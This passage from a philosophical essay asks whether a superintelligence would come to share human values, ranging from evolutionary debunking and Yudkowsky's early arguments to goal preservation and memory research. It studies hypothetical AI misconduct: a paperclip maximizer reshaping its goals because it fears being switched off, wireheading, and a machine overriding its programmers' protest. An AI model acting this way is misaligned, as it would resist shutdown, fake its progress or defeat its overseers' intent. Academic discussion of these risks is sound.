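Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to write down in full, such as making as many paperclips as possible of a given alloy, shape and size. He says that, for all he has argued, a superintelligence with such a goal would leave us "in serious trouble." The sand counter may be such a case, because its designers could define sand as mineral grains between 0.0625 and 2 millimeters across, as geologists do, and mark the edge of the beach on a map. Petersen estimates a chance of about 30 percent that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He describes his argument as the best story he can put together for that view, and he still recommends great caution.

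### The hive-bees

Even if a superintelligence would find the truth about value and act on it, we would still need some reason to think that the truth resembles what we believe now. Darwin, in *The descent of man* (1871), imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women, he wrote, would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers," and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought that such creatures would still have a conscience.

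*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) uses this kind of example to argue against realism. Street starts by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. An animal that took the danger of an act as a reason to do it would run off cliffs, and one that treated kinship as a reason to attack would kill its young. Almost everywhere, people think they should protect their own lives, favor their children over strangers and return favors. Evolution probably shaped these judgments indirectly, by giving our ancestors simpler tendencies to feel that certain responses were called for, and our considered judgments grew out of those. If we had evolved more like lions, Street suggests, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She admits that such evolutionary explanations are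 speculative, but thinks the outline is secure.

A realist must then say how evolution's influence on our values relates to the truths about value. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, so that we would arrive only by luck. One could object that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years, and that this reflection serves as a compass. Street replies that we can only test a value judgment against the facts and other value judgments, so if evolution distorted most of our judgments, we are mostly correcting distorted judgments with other distorted ones.

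The other possibility is that there is a relation, because evolution favored ancestors who could perceive what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is poor science. A parent who cares for her children leaves more descendants whether or not she ought to care for them. Street compares the judgment that we should return favors to the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap on an insect. Both link a situation to a response that helps the organism reproduce, and we can explain both without mentioning truths about value. She concludes that we should give up realism.

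Someone who remains a moral realist after reading Street has less reason to think that human ends match the moral truth. If Darwin's bee-people built a superintelligence, they would presumably expect it to confirm that sisters should kill their brothers. We would expect it to tell them to stop, but if the truth has nothing to do with how either species evolved, both expectations are equally unfounded. The same doubt applies to whether a superior intellect would find the truth at all. If reflection can't correct our starting values, more intelligence may only make a machine better at working out what follows from its own. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that such reasoning also creates difficulties for people trying to give AI good values, starting with how to state the problem.

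Realists have a good reply on behalf of at least some human values. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, assumes that pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it and pain usually bad. Evolution made us enjoy things that help us reproduce, such as food, sex, status and our children's welfare, and we came to value them because we enjoy them. If pleasure is good, the things we enjoy usually are good for us, so evolution pushed our beliefs toward the truth without our ancestors having to perceive it. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony," a phrase he takes from David Enoch, who argues similarly from the assumption that survival is good.

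Skarsaune says that if the assumption about pleasure is false, many of our beliefs about value are probably false, but realists would have to accept that anyway. He also thinks the tendencies unrelated to pleasure and pain have less influence on what we believe. For instance, returning ill for ill is contrary to Christian ethics, and most people he knows reject treating outsiders as less important.

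This reply may spare realists from concluding that most of their beliefs about value are false, but it gives much less support to a prediction about machines. If the bee-people enjoyed killing their brothers, doing so would to that extent be good for them, though not for the brothers. What is good for a creature would depend on what it had evolved to enjoy. A sand counter that feels no pleasure could accept that a good meal is good for a fisherman without having any reason to provide one. It would have such a reason only if pleasure were good in a way that gives everyone a reason to promote it, and Skarsaune deliberately leaves that stronger claim out of his assumption.

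### If the true morality doesn't favor us

If pleasure does give everyone a reason to promote it, and nothing else matters, the result could be very bad for humans. Häggström discusses a possibility that Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose *hedonistic utilitarianism* is true, so that the right thing to do is to produce the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Some arrangement of matter, which Bostrom calls *hedonium*, would produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second, and human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement. A superintelligence that knew the truth and was compelled to act on it would turn everything it could reach, including us, into hedonium.

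If utilitarianism were true but moral knowledge did not compel a superintelligence, its designers could choose what values to give it. Bostrom suggests that we might then keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the machine use the rest of the accessible universe, roughly a hundred billion galaxies, to produce pleasure. A machine compelled by the true morality would have no reason to agree to this compromise unless that morality permitted it.

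*Against Coercion* (2026) describes a similar loss of control as a consequence of realism. If there are objective moral truths and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow those truths whether or not its designers want it to, and it will differ from us wherever our values are wrong. Dung thinks that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be right, but under the argument we began with, a superior intellect would come to share the ends we find meaningful, and a machine that destroyed our music and our families for good moral reasons would not share them.

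### Where a changing goal comes to rest

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that the final goal of a machine that did this would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, and never simply making paperclips. His argument is circular here, as he admits, because the Tall Order would rule out a stable goal of making paperclips.

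Häggström generalizes Armstrong's point about possibilities in between by treating every possible final goal as a point in a space. An agent's goal starts at one point and may move as the agent thinks. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a goal can stay at nearly any point, so an agent whose goal is to count sand can keep that goal. If the Tall Order is right, every agent ends up with the goal that the true morality prescribes, and only that goal is stable.

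There could also be several stable goals, with each agent drifting toward the one nearest its starting point. The sand counter's goal might drift until it was counting every small object on Earth, while a nursing robot's might become a general concern for people's health. Even a single true morality might allow this if it left open some choices that two agents could make differently while both following it. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis allows, but they could still influence the outcome by choosing the machine's starting goal.

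Or the counter might never settle on a goal. It might turn from sand to shells, and then to caring for turtles. At some point it might pursue an end that humans find meaningful, but only until it reconsidered.

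## Whether reasoning can supply a goal or dislodge one

An agent whose goal drifts from sand to shells to turtles still has a goal at every stage. Yudkowsky (1998) argued in a mailing-list message that even an agent with no goals could reason its way to one, and he repeated the claim for general readers in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000). Others have argued that a machine would reason its way out of a goal once it realized that its makers had chosen that goal.

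### Starting from nothing

In the message, Yudkowsky was explaining why he wanted to bring about the Singularity, meaning the creation of intelligence greater than ours. His argument has three steps:

1. Start with no goals and no values.
2. Either every goal has a value of zero, or at least one goal has some other value. If every goal has zero value, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility can't affect any choice. The agent can therefore act as if at least one goal has value, even though it hasn't shown that one does.
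3. The agent doesn't know which goal this is, but a superintelligence could probably find out and would then do what is right. Creating a superintelligence is therefore worthwhile as a means to the unknown goal.

Suppose q is the chance that something matters, and V is the value of an act if something does. If nothing matters, the act is worth 0, so its expected value is qV. If one act would be worth 10 and another 4, a q of 0.01 gives them expected values of 0.1 and 0.04, and a q of 0.5 gives them 5 and 2. The first act has the higher expected value for any q above zero, so the agent doesn't need to know what q is. Unlike Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, this argument works with stakes of any size.

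In *Re: FAQ Additions*, a reply to an incredulous Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1999) applied the argument to machines. A machine that can reason about goals in general will have rules of thumb that apply to any goal, such as that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. If the machine applies this rule to the unknown goal, it has something to do, which is to think about what the goal might be.

Yudkowsky thought that a machine programmed to make humans happy would reason its way to its own estimate of how much human happiness was worth. The estimate would probably be positive, but the machine's priorities would almost certainly differ a little from the ones it had been given. He worried that the conflict between the two sets of priorities might drive the machine insane, so he preferred explaining goals to a machine over imposing them. Bostrom asked whether he would object to giving superintelligences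 a fundamental respect for human rights, since any objective morality would lead them to correct it later. Yudkowsky said he could accept that but would be happier without the initial goals.

### What the blank slate already contains

In Step 2, the agent picks the act with the highest expected objective value. An agent with no goals has no reason to do this. It might calculate that one act is worth 0.1 and another 0.04, but it will prefer the first only if it prefers more objective value to less. An agent with that preference already has a goal, even if it doesn't yet know what the goal requires. Similarly, a courier who can't open a sealed address until she reaches the station already has a job, though she doesn't yet know where it will take her.

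Even if maximizing expected value is simply what reasoning is, and not a goal, the formula works equally well for making paperclips and for helping patients. Using it to maximize objective worth is a substantive choice, and nothing in a blank slate would lead an agent to make it.

Yudkowsky's message also shows where his own preference came from. He assumes that moral questions have real answers that don't depend on the observer. His defense is that if there are no such answers, he can do whatever he wants, and he wants to behave as if there are. This is reasonable for someone who wants that, but the agent in step 1 doesn't want anything, so it can't use this defense.

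The argument also needs some information about whether V is positive or negative. Without it, knowing that something matters doesn't help an agent decide whether to act. In the message to Bostrom, the unknown goal has a nonzero value, which could be positive or negative. Suppose the chance that something matters is 0.01, split equally between an act being worth +10 and its being worth −10. The act's expected value is 0.005 × 10 + 0.005 × (−10) + 0.99 × 0 = 0, the same as doing nothing.

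Yudkowsky's step 3 partly answers this, because the agent can try to find out whether the act is good or bad. If it could do so without risk, it would perform the act only if it was good, and the expected value would be 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, which is better than nothing. But there is a risk if finding out requires building a superintelligence. Building it might itself be bad, or the superintelligence might discover what is right and not do it. And finding out is worth 0.05 only to an agent that already cares about objective value.

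If the argument worked, the goal it produced might have nothing to do with human life. Yudkowsky expected the objective morality to be about as strange as quantum physics. *Re: Socialism, Intelligence, and Posthumanity*, another message in the same archive, suggests that the true meaning of life could be "some kind of exotic knot of energy."

The argument also allows for a machine that stops acting. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, lists reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone. One, which he considers moderately probable, is that a superintelligence might become certain that all goals have zero value. Its system of provisional goals would then collapse, and it would become "quiescent." On this view, even one chance in a billion that meaning exists would keep the machine working as hard as ever, so it would stop only if it put the chance at zero.

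But if every goal has zero value, doing nothing has zero value too. Stopping and continuing are then tied, and what the machine does next depends on its program's tie-breaking rule. If the rule is to repeat the last action, the machine will continue forever. The sand counter would have no tie to break, because it ranks a full count above no count regardless of their objective values.

### The people who would rather not die

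In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) objected that objective meaning and no meaning at all are not the only possibilities. He wrote that his own goals were real goals but had value only to him. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that either some goal has objective value or none does. But even if none does, goals may still matter to someone, and then that case doesn't cancel out.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that something matters objectively, and that in this case a reckless AI project would produce 10 units of value and a careful one 9. If nothing matters objectively, the reckless project kills people who want to live, and the careful one spares them, which is worth 5 units to them. Someone who counts only objective value chooses the reckless project, because its expected value is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and the careful project's is 0.09. Counting the wish to live as well raises the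 careful project's expected value to 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.04, which makes it the better choice.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how a similar thought started Yudkowsky's own change of mind. By 2000 he believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, and that nobody could therefore have a justifiable conflict of interest over it. Then he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He had an easy answer, that if life was meaningless, it wouldn't be right to respect their preferences either. But people with such preferences would have a reason to oppose his project now, while it was still possible that life had meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, was probably one of them.

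Yudkowsky regarded this as a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory, and he set out to fix it by designing a backup morality for machines that didn't find their own motivation through pure logic. For the first time he had to think about how to write a morality into an AI without relying on a mysterious rightness that the AI would detect for itself. As he worked out the details, morality slowly became less mysterious to him, and he gave up his original view.

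He now says his mistake was equating "right" with "universally compelling argument," meaning an argument that would move any mind to act. If rightness is what moves every superintelligence, the only alternative seems to be a superintelligence that nothing moves. His reasoning let him disregard that case, since a machine that does nothing can't make one choice better than another. But he overlooked a machine that no such argument moves and that still acts, because its goal is to count sand. His reasoning would have this flaw even if he had never changed his mind.

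Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Getting up in the morning*, wrote that anyone who wants to know whether life has a meaning must first understand what makes people ask. In his account, evolution gave people rules for arguing about morality as well as particular moral feelings, and so accidentally produced creatures who look for a meaning of life instead of being content with the goals they were born with. He doesn't identify the rules or give evidence for this history. But if he is broadly right, a machine with a different history might never look for a meaning, however well it reasoned.

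### The machine that learns who made its goal

Someone who expects a machine to have an existential crisis can accept all of this and argue that a machine with a goal would still have one. To turn a planet into paperclips, a machine must represent the objects around it, and it will eventually represent itself as one of them. It will then notice that it didn't choose its goal. People can question the urges that evolution gave them and sometimes override them, so a more intelligent machine should be able to do the same. It will see that making paperclips is trivial, discard that goal and look for one that reason demands. Constraints won't prevent this, because a superintelligence can get around them. So its designers might as well build it without a goal and let it choose.

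The beginning of this argument is plausible, since a capable machine probably would have an accurate picture of itself and its origins. But "my designers gave me this goal" is a fact about the past, and the sand counter can know it without wanting to do anything about it. Even if the machine steps back from its goal in Nagel's sense, it still has that goal. People who believe in the crisis tend to ask why the machine wouldn't adopt a better goal, when they need to explain why it would.

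It's also unclear why an outside origin should count against a goal. Any goal the machine reasoned its way to would have an outside origin too, because its way of reasoning came from its designers. If it distrusts whatever they gave it, it should distrust the standard it uses to judge paperclips trivial.

People do override their evolved urges, but usually for the sake of something else they want. Evolution left people with many drives, and a crisis often begins when two of them conflict. A man might discover at 50 that his ambition has driven away his friends. A machine with a single goal has no second drive to conflict with it. A machine with many partly conflicting values, which Heylighen thinks any real intelligence needs, might well have such a crisis, but it would be choosing between values it already had.

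A defender of the argument might argue that all agents with goals share a deeper one. On this view, the paperclip maximizer ultimately wants the fulfillment that comes from achieving its purpose, rather than the paperclips themselves. Fulfillment is then what really matters, and a rational agent should promote it for everyone. We can test whether the machine wants fulfillment by offering it a button that would give it that feeling and stop all paperclip production. If it wants paperclips, it won't press the button. And if it does want fulfillment, it wants its own, so it would need another reason to care about anyone else's.

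Some people have tried to calculate where a crisis would lead, but the result depends entirely on how we list the options, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a machine must choose between altruism, utilitarianism and egoism, and we have no idea which it will pick. If we give each a probability of one-third, the chance of a friendly machine is two-thirds, because altruism and utilitarianism would both be good for us. If we instead divide the options into egoism and everything else, the chance is one-half. An egoist can also have any number of private goals, and if we list a million of these separately beside altruism and utilitarianism, the chance falls to 2 in 1,000,002.

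### Which goal judges the change

Häggström's paperclip maximizer used its existing goal to judge a proposed new one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) applies the same test to agents in general. An agent with the utility function U that considers adopting W compares the expected value of U if its future self pursues U with the expected value of U if its future self pursues W. It ignores the expected value of W. Suppose the sand counter has a 90 percent chance of finishing its count and would be certain to succeed if it counted the leaves on one small tree instead. A leaf counter would give the switch a score of 1, but by the sand counter's own standard, the switch reduces the expected score from 0.9 to about 0. The sand counter would therefore reject the easier goal, and it would reject a nobler one for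 the same reason.

A change in behavior can look like a change of final goal when it isn't one. Miller and colleagues consider an agent that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it finds a proof, it begins to act very differently, but its utility function stays the same. Häggström's machine makes paperclips only until it finds a worthier goal. If it stopped, an onlooker might say it had found its life meaningless, but it would still be following its original instructions.

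A machine might also tamper with its measure of success. Suppose the sand counter has a register that records its progress, and it discovers that it can write in the final total. AI researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers. Miller and colleagues say that a machine whose goal was to count sand wouldn't do this, because a false total doesn't help it count sand. If it does tamper with the register, we were wrong about its goal, which must have been to maximize the number in the register.

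They may be right about the example, but if we conclude from every apparent change of goal that the agent's real goal was something else, then goals never change by definition, and we can't predict anything from the principle. To use it, we need to know a machine's goal before we see what the machine does. The principle also covers only changes that the agent considers and chooses, not those caused by a damaged circuit or a programmer who edits the goal.

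### When other agents reward a different goal

In Bostrom's example of promise-keeping, an agent serves its present goal by adopting another, because other agents care what its goals are. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a machine needs Alice to play Nice and promises to reward her if she does. Suppose Nice is worth 10 to the machine, or 7 if it gives her the reward. Once she has played Nice, the machine would rather keep the full 10. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, which leaves the machine with 0.

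Suppose the machine visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5. If Alice plays Nice, cheating is now worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the machine and paying is worth 7, so it will pay. Alice can see this and plays Nice. By its *old* utility function, the machine now gets 7 instead of 0, so it had a good reason to change. Similarly, a machine is a poor target for blackmail if it can show that its utility function heavily penalizes giving in to threats.

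A good reputation can sometimes earn an agent trust without any change of goal. But a reputation may be harder to keep for a machine that can rewrite its goals. If it cheats one partner, it can then make itself honest in a way that future partners can check. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, and the first partner has less reason to trust it.

Miller and colleagues extend the idea in a short story. A paperclip maximizer fears that its programmers will turn it off, so it gives their wishes half the weight in its utility function. Later it divides the weight equally among paperclips, the programmers' wishes and the flourishing of humanity. It rewrites its code so that people can verify the change. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that will switch it back, and it uses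 a lot of computing power to look for one.

How much of its goal a machine gives up depends on how powerful the other agents are. If it is by far the most powerful, it can ignore the others and keep its goal. If a few others are powerful enough to matter, it will probably make some changes. If it competes with many equals and barely survives, it may give up nearly everything for a utility function designed to win allies and deter enemies. By the end of the story, thousands of superintelligences share almost the same goals as a result of this process. The change can be gradual. If each bargain reduced the weight given to paperclips by a tenth, about 12 percent of the original weight would remain after twenty bargains.

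Miller and colleagues present this as a violation of the orthogonality thesis, since a machine's intelligence would affect what its final goals became. Their examples count against a strong version of the thesis, which holds that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They do not challenge a weak version, which requires only that nearly every such pairing can exist in at least one environment.

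The paper offers reasoning and a story but reports no tests. Its reasoning about promises is sound wherever agents can inspect one another's goals, which may be rare. Its scenario of universal competition is much more speculative. Even there, the machine's goal changes because of pressure from other agents. The first change serves the original goal, and the machines end up agreeing about whatever helps them survive. A sand-counting machine might come to value human flourishing because humans could switch it off, but it could have thought about human flourishing for a thousand years without coming to value it.

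### The machine that knows it misunderstood

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, thinks reasoning alone would dislodge at least some goals. He considers a familiar warning about a machine whose programmers tell it to make people happy. It decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The programmers protest that they meant nothing of the kind, and the machine understands the protest but goes ahead anyway.

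Loosemore finds this incoherent. The machine must know that its concepts don't fit the world exactly, that its probabilities may be wrong, that it has had to cut its searches short and that its designers can make mistakes. When they say that its plan is the result of such a mistake, it ought to take them seriously. The warning makes sense only if the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a mind intelligent enough to be unstoppable couldn't tolerate the contradiction, and would most likely notice the flaw in its design and modify itself to be safe.

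He blames the warnings on one idea of how to build a mind, in which explicit statements represent the world and the machine's goals, and a utility function ranks the results. He prefers a design in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once. The values of such a system would be spread throughout it and would take context into account. He says there are no working general intelligences of the first kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people are all examples of the second. Today's most capable AI systems run on neural networks, which are closer to the second kind, so he may have been right that such systems wouldn't be built around one written goal.

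But the contradiction Loosemore describes depends on the machine's goal. "My programmers meant something else" and "I am going to use the drip" conflict only if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant. Otherwise, it can agree that they made a mistake in writing its goal and still have that goal. Many of the seven billion people he mentions also know what someone else intended and do something different.

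Loosemore quotes an earlier exchange about the same point. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence trained to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Bill Hibbard replied that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. It surely could, but that would not stop it unless it also cared about the difference. Yudkowsky thought such critics were imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the code and decides whether to follow it. But the machine has only its code, and any part that checks the rest is code too.

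Programmers could write such a check and require the machine to ask them before it acts. Yudkowsky warned that a machine designed to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore reasonably asks why it would do that before asking them. A machine that followed a rule to ask first would ask, but that rule is different from a goal of getting the answer yes. The machine would then be safe because its programmers gave it the rule, not because it reasoned its way to safety from a goal that didn't include the rule.

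Loosemore's point about fallibility is strongest when a machine is unsure what its goal means. Suppose the nanny's goal is happiness in whatever sense its programmers intended, and it is 90 percent sure that they meant pleasure. The drip is worth 1 if they did and −20 if they didn't. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the nanny leaves people alone and asks what the programmers meant. But if its goal is to maximize the reading on a particular happiness detector, the programmers' protest is no evidence about what the detector will read.

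### When a goal no longer refers to anything

An agent can preserve its goal only as long as the goal can still rank its options, and new knowledge sometimes prevents that. A machine's goal may refer to things in its model of the world. If the machine replaces that model with a better one that doesn't contain those things, the goal may no longer be well defined. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that exist according to a model.

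The sand counter might have a mild one. Suppose its first model treats grains as separate, permanent objects. It then learns that grains crack and dissolve, that salt cements some of them together, and that a grain has no sharp edge at the scale of atoms. It now needs a rule for when a cluster of atoms is one grain. Several sensible rules would give nearly the same total, so it can pick one and go on counting.

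Max Tegmark gave a harder case in 2014, in which someone tells a machine to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. The machine begins by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, but then it comes to fully understand human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls.

If the machine is only nearly certain that souls don't exist, it can keep trying to save them. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to their existence, and one plan would save 10 souls if there are any, while another would save 4. The expected numbers saved are 0.01 and 0.004, so it still prefers the first plan. Yudkowsky used the same cancellation, which works here because the machine already cares about souls.

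If a machine designed to save souls becomes certain that souls don't exist, or finds that the idea of a soul never made sense, every plan gets the same score or no score at all. The machine can't use its old goal to choose a new one, because it can't rank the candidates by how many souls they would save. It might freeze or act at random. It might keep using its old model of the world to evaluate plans, or look for the nearest thing to a soul in its new model, such as a human mind. What it does depends on its design, and its programmers may not have thought about this case.

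A machine with a single goal could therefore lose that goal just by learning more about the world. A machine built to save souls might learn that there are none to save, which is different from learning that saving them isn't worth doing. The sand counter is less likely to lose its goal this way, because sand exists. Tegmark suggested that a goal such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life might also turn out to be undefined. If so, a machine told to care about meaning could be left without a goal while the sand counter still had one.

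## What perfect recall and endless time would add

The probe in *Star Trek* spends a very long time gathering knowledge before it asks whether there is anything more. Someone could accept that reasoning alone doesn't give a machine human values and still expect that adding memory and time would. A machine that remembered everything people had ever written about how to live, and had centuries to think it over, might come to want a life like theirs.

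### The absent-minded driver

Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall to game theory in 1953. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define perfect recall in terms of an agent's experience, meaning the sequence of situations it has faced, as far as it could tell them apart, and the actions it took in them. An agent has perfect recall if, whenever it can't distinguish between two situations, its experience leading up to both is the same. The definition covers only the agent's own past, so a counter that had never visited the north shore could have perfect recall and know nothing about the sand there.

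In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home late at night. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will have to stay at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He isn't allowed to keep a note.

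He can't plan to do different things at exits he can't tell apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance each time. If he continues with probability p at every exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². Tossing a coin, with p = 1/2, gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The highest expected payoff is 4/3, at p = 2/3, where the slope 4 − 6p is zero. A driver who remembers passing the first exit can take the second and get 4.

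Randomizing helps the driver only because he can return to the same decision without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, for an agent who never does so, some fixed plan is always at least as good as any random one. The driver gets home with probability 2/9 if he randomizes at the exits, but he could never get home if he tossed a coin in the bar to choose between always exiting and never exiting. Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper state it, is that these two ways of randomizing are equivalent in exactly those games that have perfect recall.

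The example became famous because the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan on the road. Suppose he can't randomize and has decided never to exit. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the motel. Yet he has learned nothing unexpected, and his preferences haven't changed. Randomizing doesn't remove the difficulty. A driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 will think he has a 60 percent chance of being at the first exit, and by the same reasoning he should then continue with probability 1/3. A published reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agrees that the considerations differ between the bar and the road but denies that there is any inconsistency.

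The dispute is about how a forgetful agent should reason, and the payoffs stay the same throughout. Memory raises the driver's expected payoff from 4/3 to 4, a gain of 8/3. A relief worker on the same road might want to reach the disastrous area at the first exit, and assign 4 to that exit and 0 to everything else. Memory would gain her nothing, since she can take any exit she comes to. How much perfect recall helps an agent depends on its goals, which perfect recall doesn't change.

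### Remembering what people have said about meaning

Suppose the sand counter has also read everything humans have written about the meaning of life and forgets none of it. It can recite Tolstoy's *A Confession* from any page, list the replies to it and predict which passages will move a reader. If the ministry planned to cancel the survey, the counter could use this knowledge to write a touching appeal. But "people find it meaningful to raise children" is a fact about people, and the counter can remember it without caring about it.

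In 2006, someone on the mailing list where Yudkowsky posted many of his early messages asked what goal a mind would adopt once it had met all its goals for accumulating knowledge. Anissimov (2006) replied in *What would an AGI be interested in?* that people need to keep making up goals to justify their existence, but not all minds do. A machine programmed to acquire knowledge might go on forever, because there is always more to learn. It might also find that no further action would make any difference to its goal and stop, or it might settle into a steady pattern of behavior.

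Anissimov also claimed that no goal is inherently meaningful, which a moral realist would deny, but his answer doesn't depend on this claim. Even if some goals are inherently meaningful, a knowledge-gathering machine that has run out of things to learn will look for a meaningful goal only if it already wants one.

What a machine reads may still affect its goals if its makers train it in a way that allows this. Heylighen thinks language models absorb human values as they learn to continue human texts. If so, the training changes the machine, and it could do so even if the machine could not recall a single sentence afterward. A machine whose goal is already fixed can store the same texts without changing its goal. Perfect recall may even make that goal more stable, since the machine can't forget its instructions.

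### Funes and the mnemonist

Perhaps a perfect memory would instead prevent a machine from thinking about its purpose. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious" (1942), a young Uruguayan named Ireneo Funes suffers a head injury and afterward remembers everything he perceives, including the shapes of the clouds on a particular date. But he needs a whole day to reconstruct one day of his past. He learns four languages without effort, yet the narrator suspects that he was not very capable of thought, because "to think is to forget differences, to generalize, to abstract." If the narrator is right about every mind, a counter with perfect recall might remember each scoop of sand but never form the idea of its work as a whole, so it could hardly ask what the work was for.

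*Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* (Fornazzari, Leggieri and colleagues, 2018) compares Funes with a real person, the Soviet journalist Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the neuropsychologist A. R. Luria studied for more than 30 years. Shereshevsky could repeat a long list of words and a long formula as accurately after 12 or 16 years as on the first day. He had great trouble with poetry, metaphors and abstract ideas, and said he could understand only what he could visualize. Faces confused him because he saw them as changing patterns of light and shade.

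Shereshevsky closely resembles Funes, but he had other unusual traits that could explain his difficulties. He had synaesthesia, so a noise could make him see a color or taste something. If he read while eating, the taste of the food kept him from following the meaning of the words. Fornazzari and colleagues suggest that he was also autistic, and that this contributed both to his memory and to his trouble with abstraction. This is only a hypothesis, since they are diagnosing him decades after his death, but it shows why we can't tell from one man whether remembering too much causes literal thinking. A review of Luria's book in The New York Review of Books also treats his "extraordinarily concrete mode of thinking" as a peculiarity in addition to his memory.

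### People who remember nearly every day

Better evidence comes from people who can recall almost any day of their lives. In 2006, Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described the first modern case, a woman they called AJ. Given a date, she could say what she had been doing and what day of the week it was. UC Irvine's *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* quotes a description of her memory as "nonstop, uncontrollable, and automatic." Researchers now call the ability highly superior autobiographical memory, or HSAM, and have found almost a hundred people with it.

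*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 20 studies found up to February 2023. Eight describe one person each, and the others had between 8 and 33 participants with HSAM. Some people took part in several studies, so adding up the samples would count them more than once.

None of these people has perfect recall in Kuhn's sense. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) compared 30 of them with controls who had ordinary memories. The two groups recalled about the same number of events from a week earlier, and the HSAM group did better only for events from a month, a year or ten years before. In another test, people with HSAM remembered unusually well what they had told an experimenter about their own lives, but remembered the experimenter's stories no better than controls did. They can also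 forget on request. In *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*, 12 people with HSAM and 30 controls saw words followed by an instruction to remember or forget them, and the instruction to forget worked about equally well in both groups.

The group studies that Talbot and colleagues reviewed also tested reasoning, feelings and psychological symptoms:

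| What researchers measured | People with HSAM | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 20 | Similar to controls |
| Tolerance for ambiguity | 20 | Lower than controls |
| Creative thinking | 14 | Similar to controls |
| False memories | 20 | As common as in controls, and slightly more common on one task |
| Empathy | 20 | Normal |
| Memory of their own feelings about an election | 33 | No better than controls |
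| Depression | 11 | Minimal range |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 30 | Similar to people diagnosed with the disorder |

These people generally had normal intelligence. AJ did poorly on a test of switching between rules, but some others did well on tests of similar skills. They don't resemble Funes much, except perhaps in their discomfort with ambiguity. They don't remember everything, so they can't refute Borges's narrator, but they show that a person can remember thousands of ordinary days and still reason about as well as anyone else.

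Funes's case has a more direct answer for a machine. Forgetting details may be one way to form a general idea, but it isn't the only way. The sand counter can store both a separate record of every grain and the total, because computing the total doesn't require deleting any records. It would need enough memory for both and a way to decide which to consult.

The findings on wellbeing are mixed. AJ called her remembering "totally exhausting," took medication for anxiety and had periods of depression, and two other people studied individually had depression at the time. But BB, a 20-year-old man, was healthy, and GC, also a man, had no clinical symptoms at 75 or 80. It isn't clear how most people with HSAM avoid being overwhelmed. In *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) propose that people with HSAM are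 unusually good at keeping memories out of consciousness.

The 2024 review reports no measure of what these people value or whether they find their lives meaningful, so we don't know whether their memories have changed their ends. Some of what they told interviewers suggests that they may remember so much because they care about their own past. They enjoy going over their memories, for instance while stuck in traffic, and some say their memory began to excel after they understood how important it was to remember. That explanation would also fit the finding about the experimenter's stories, which they had no special reason to care about.

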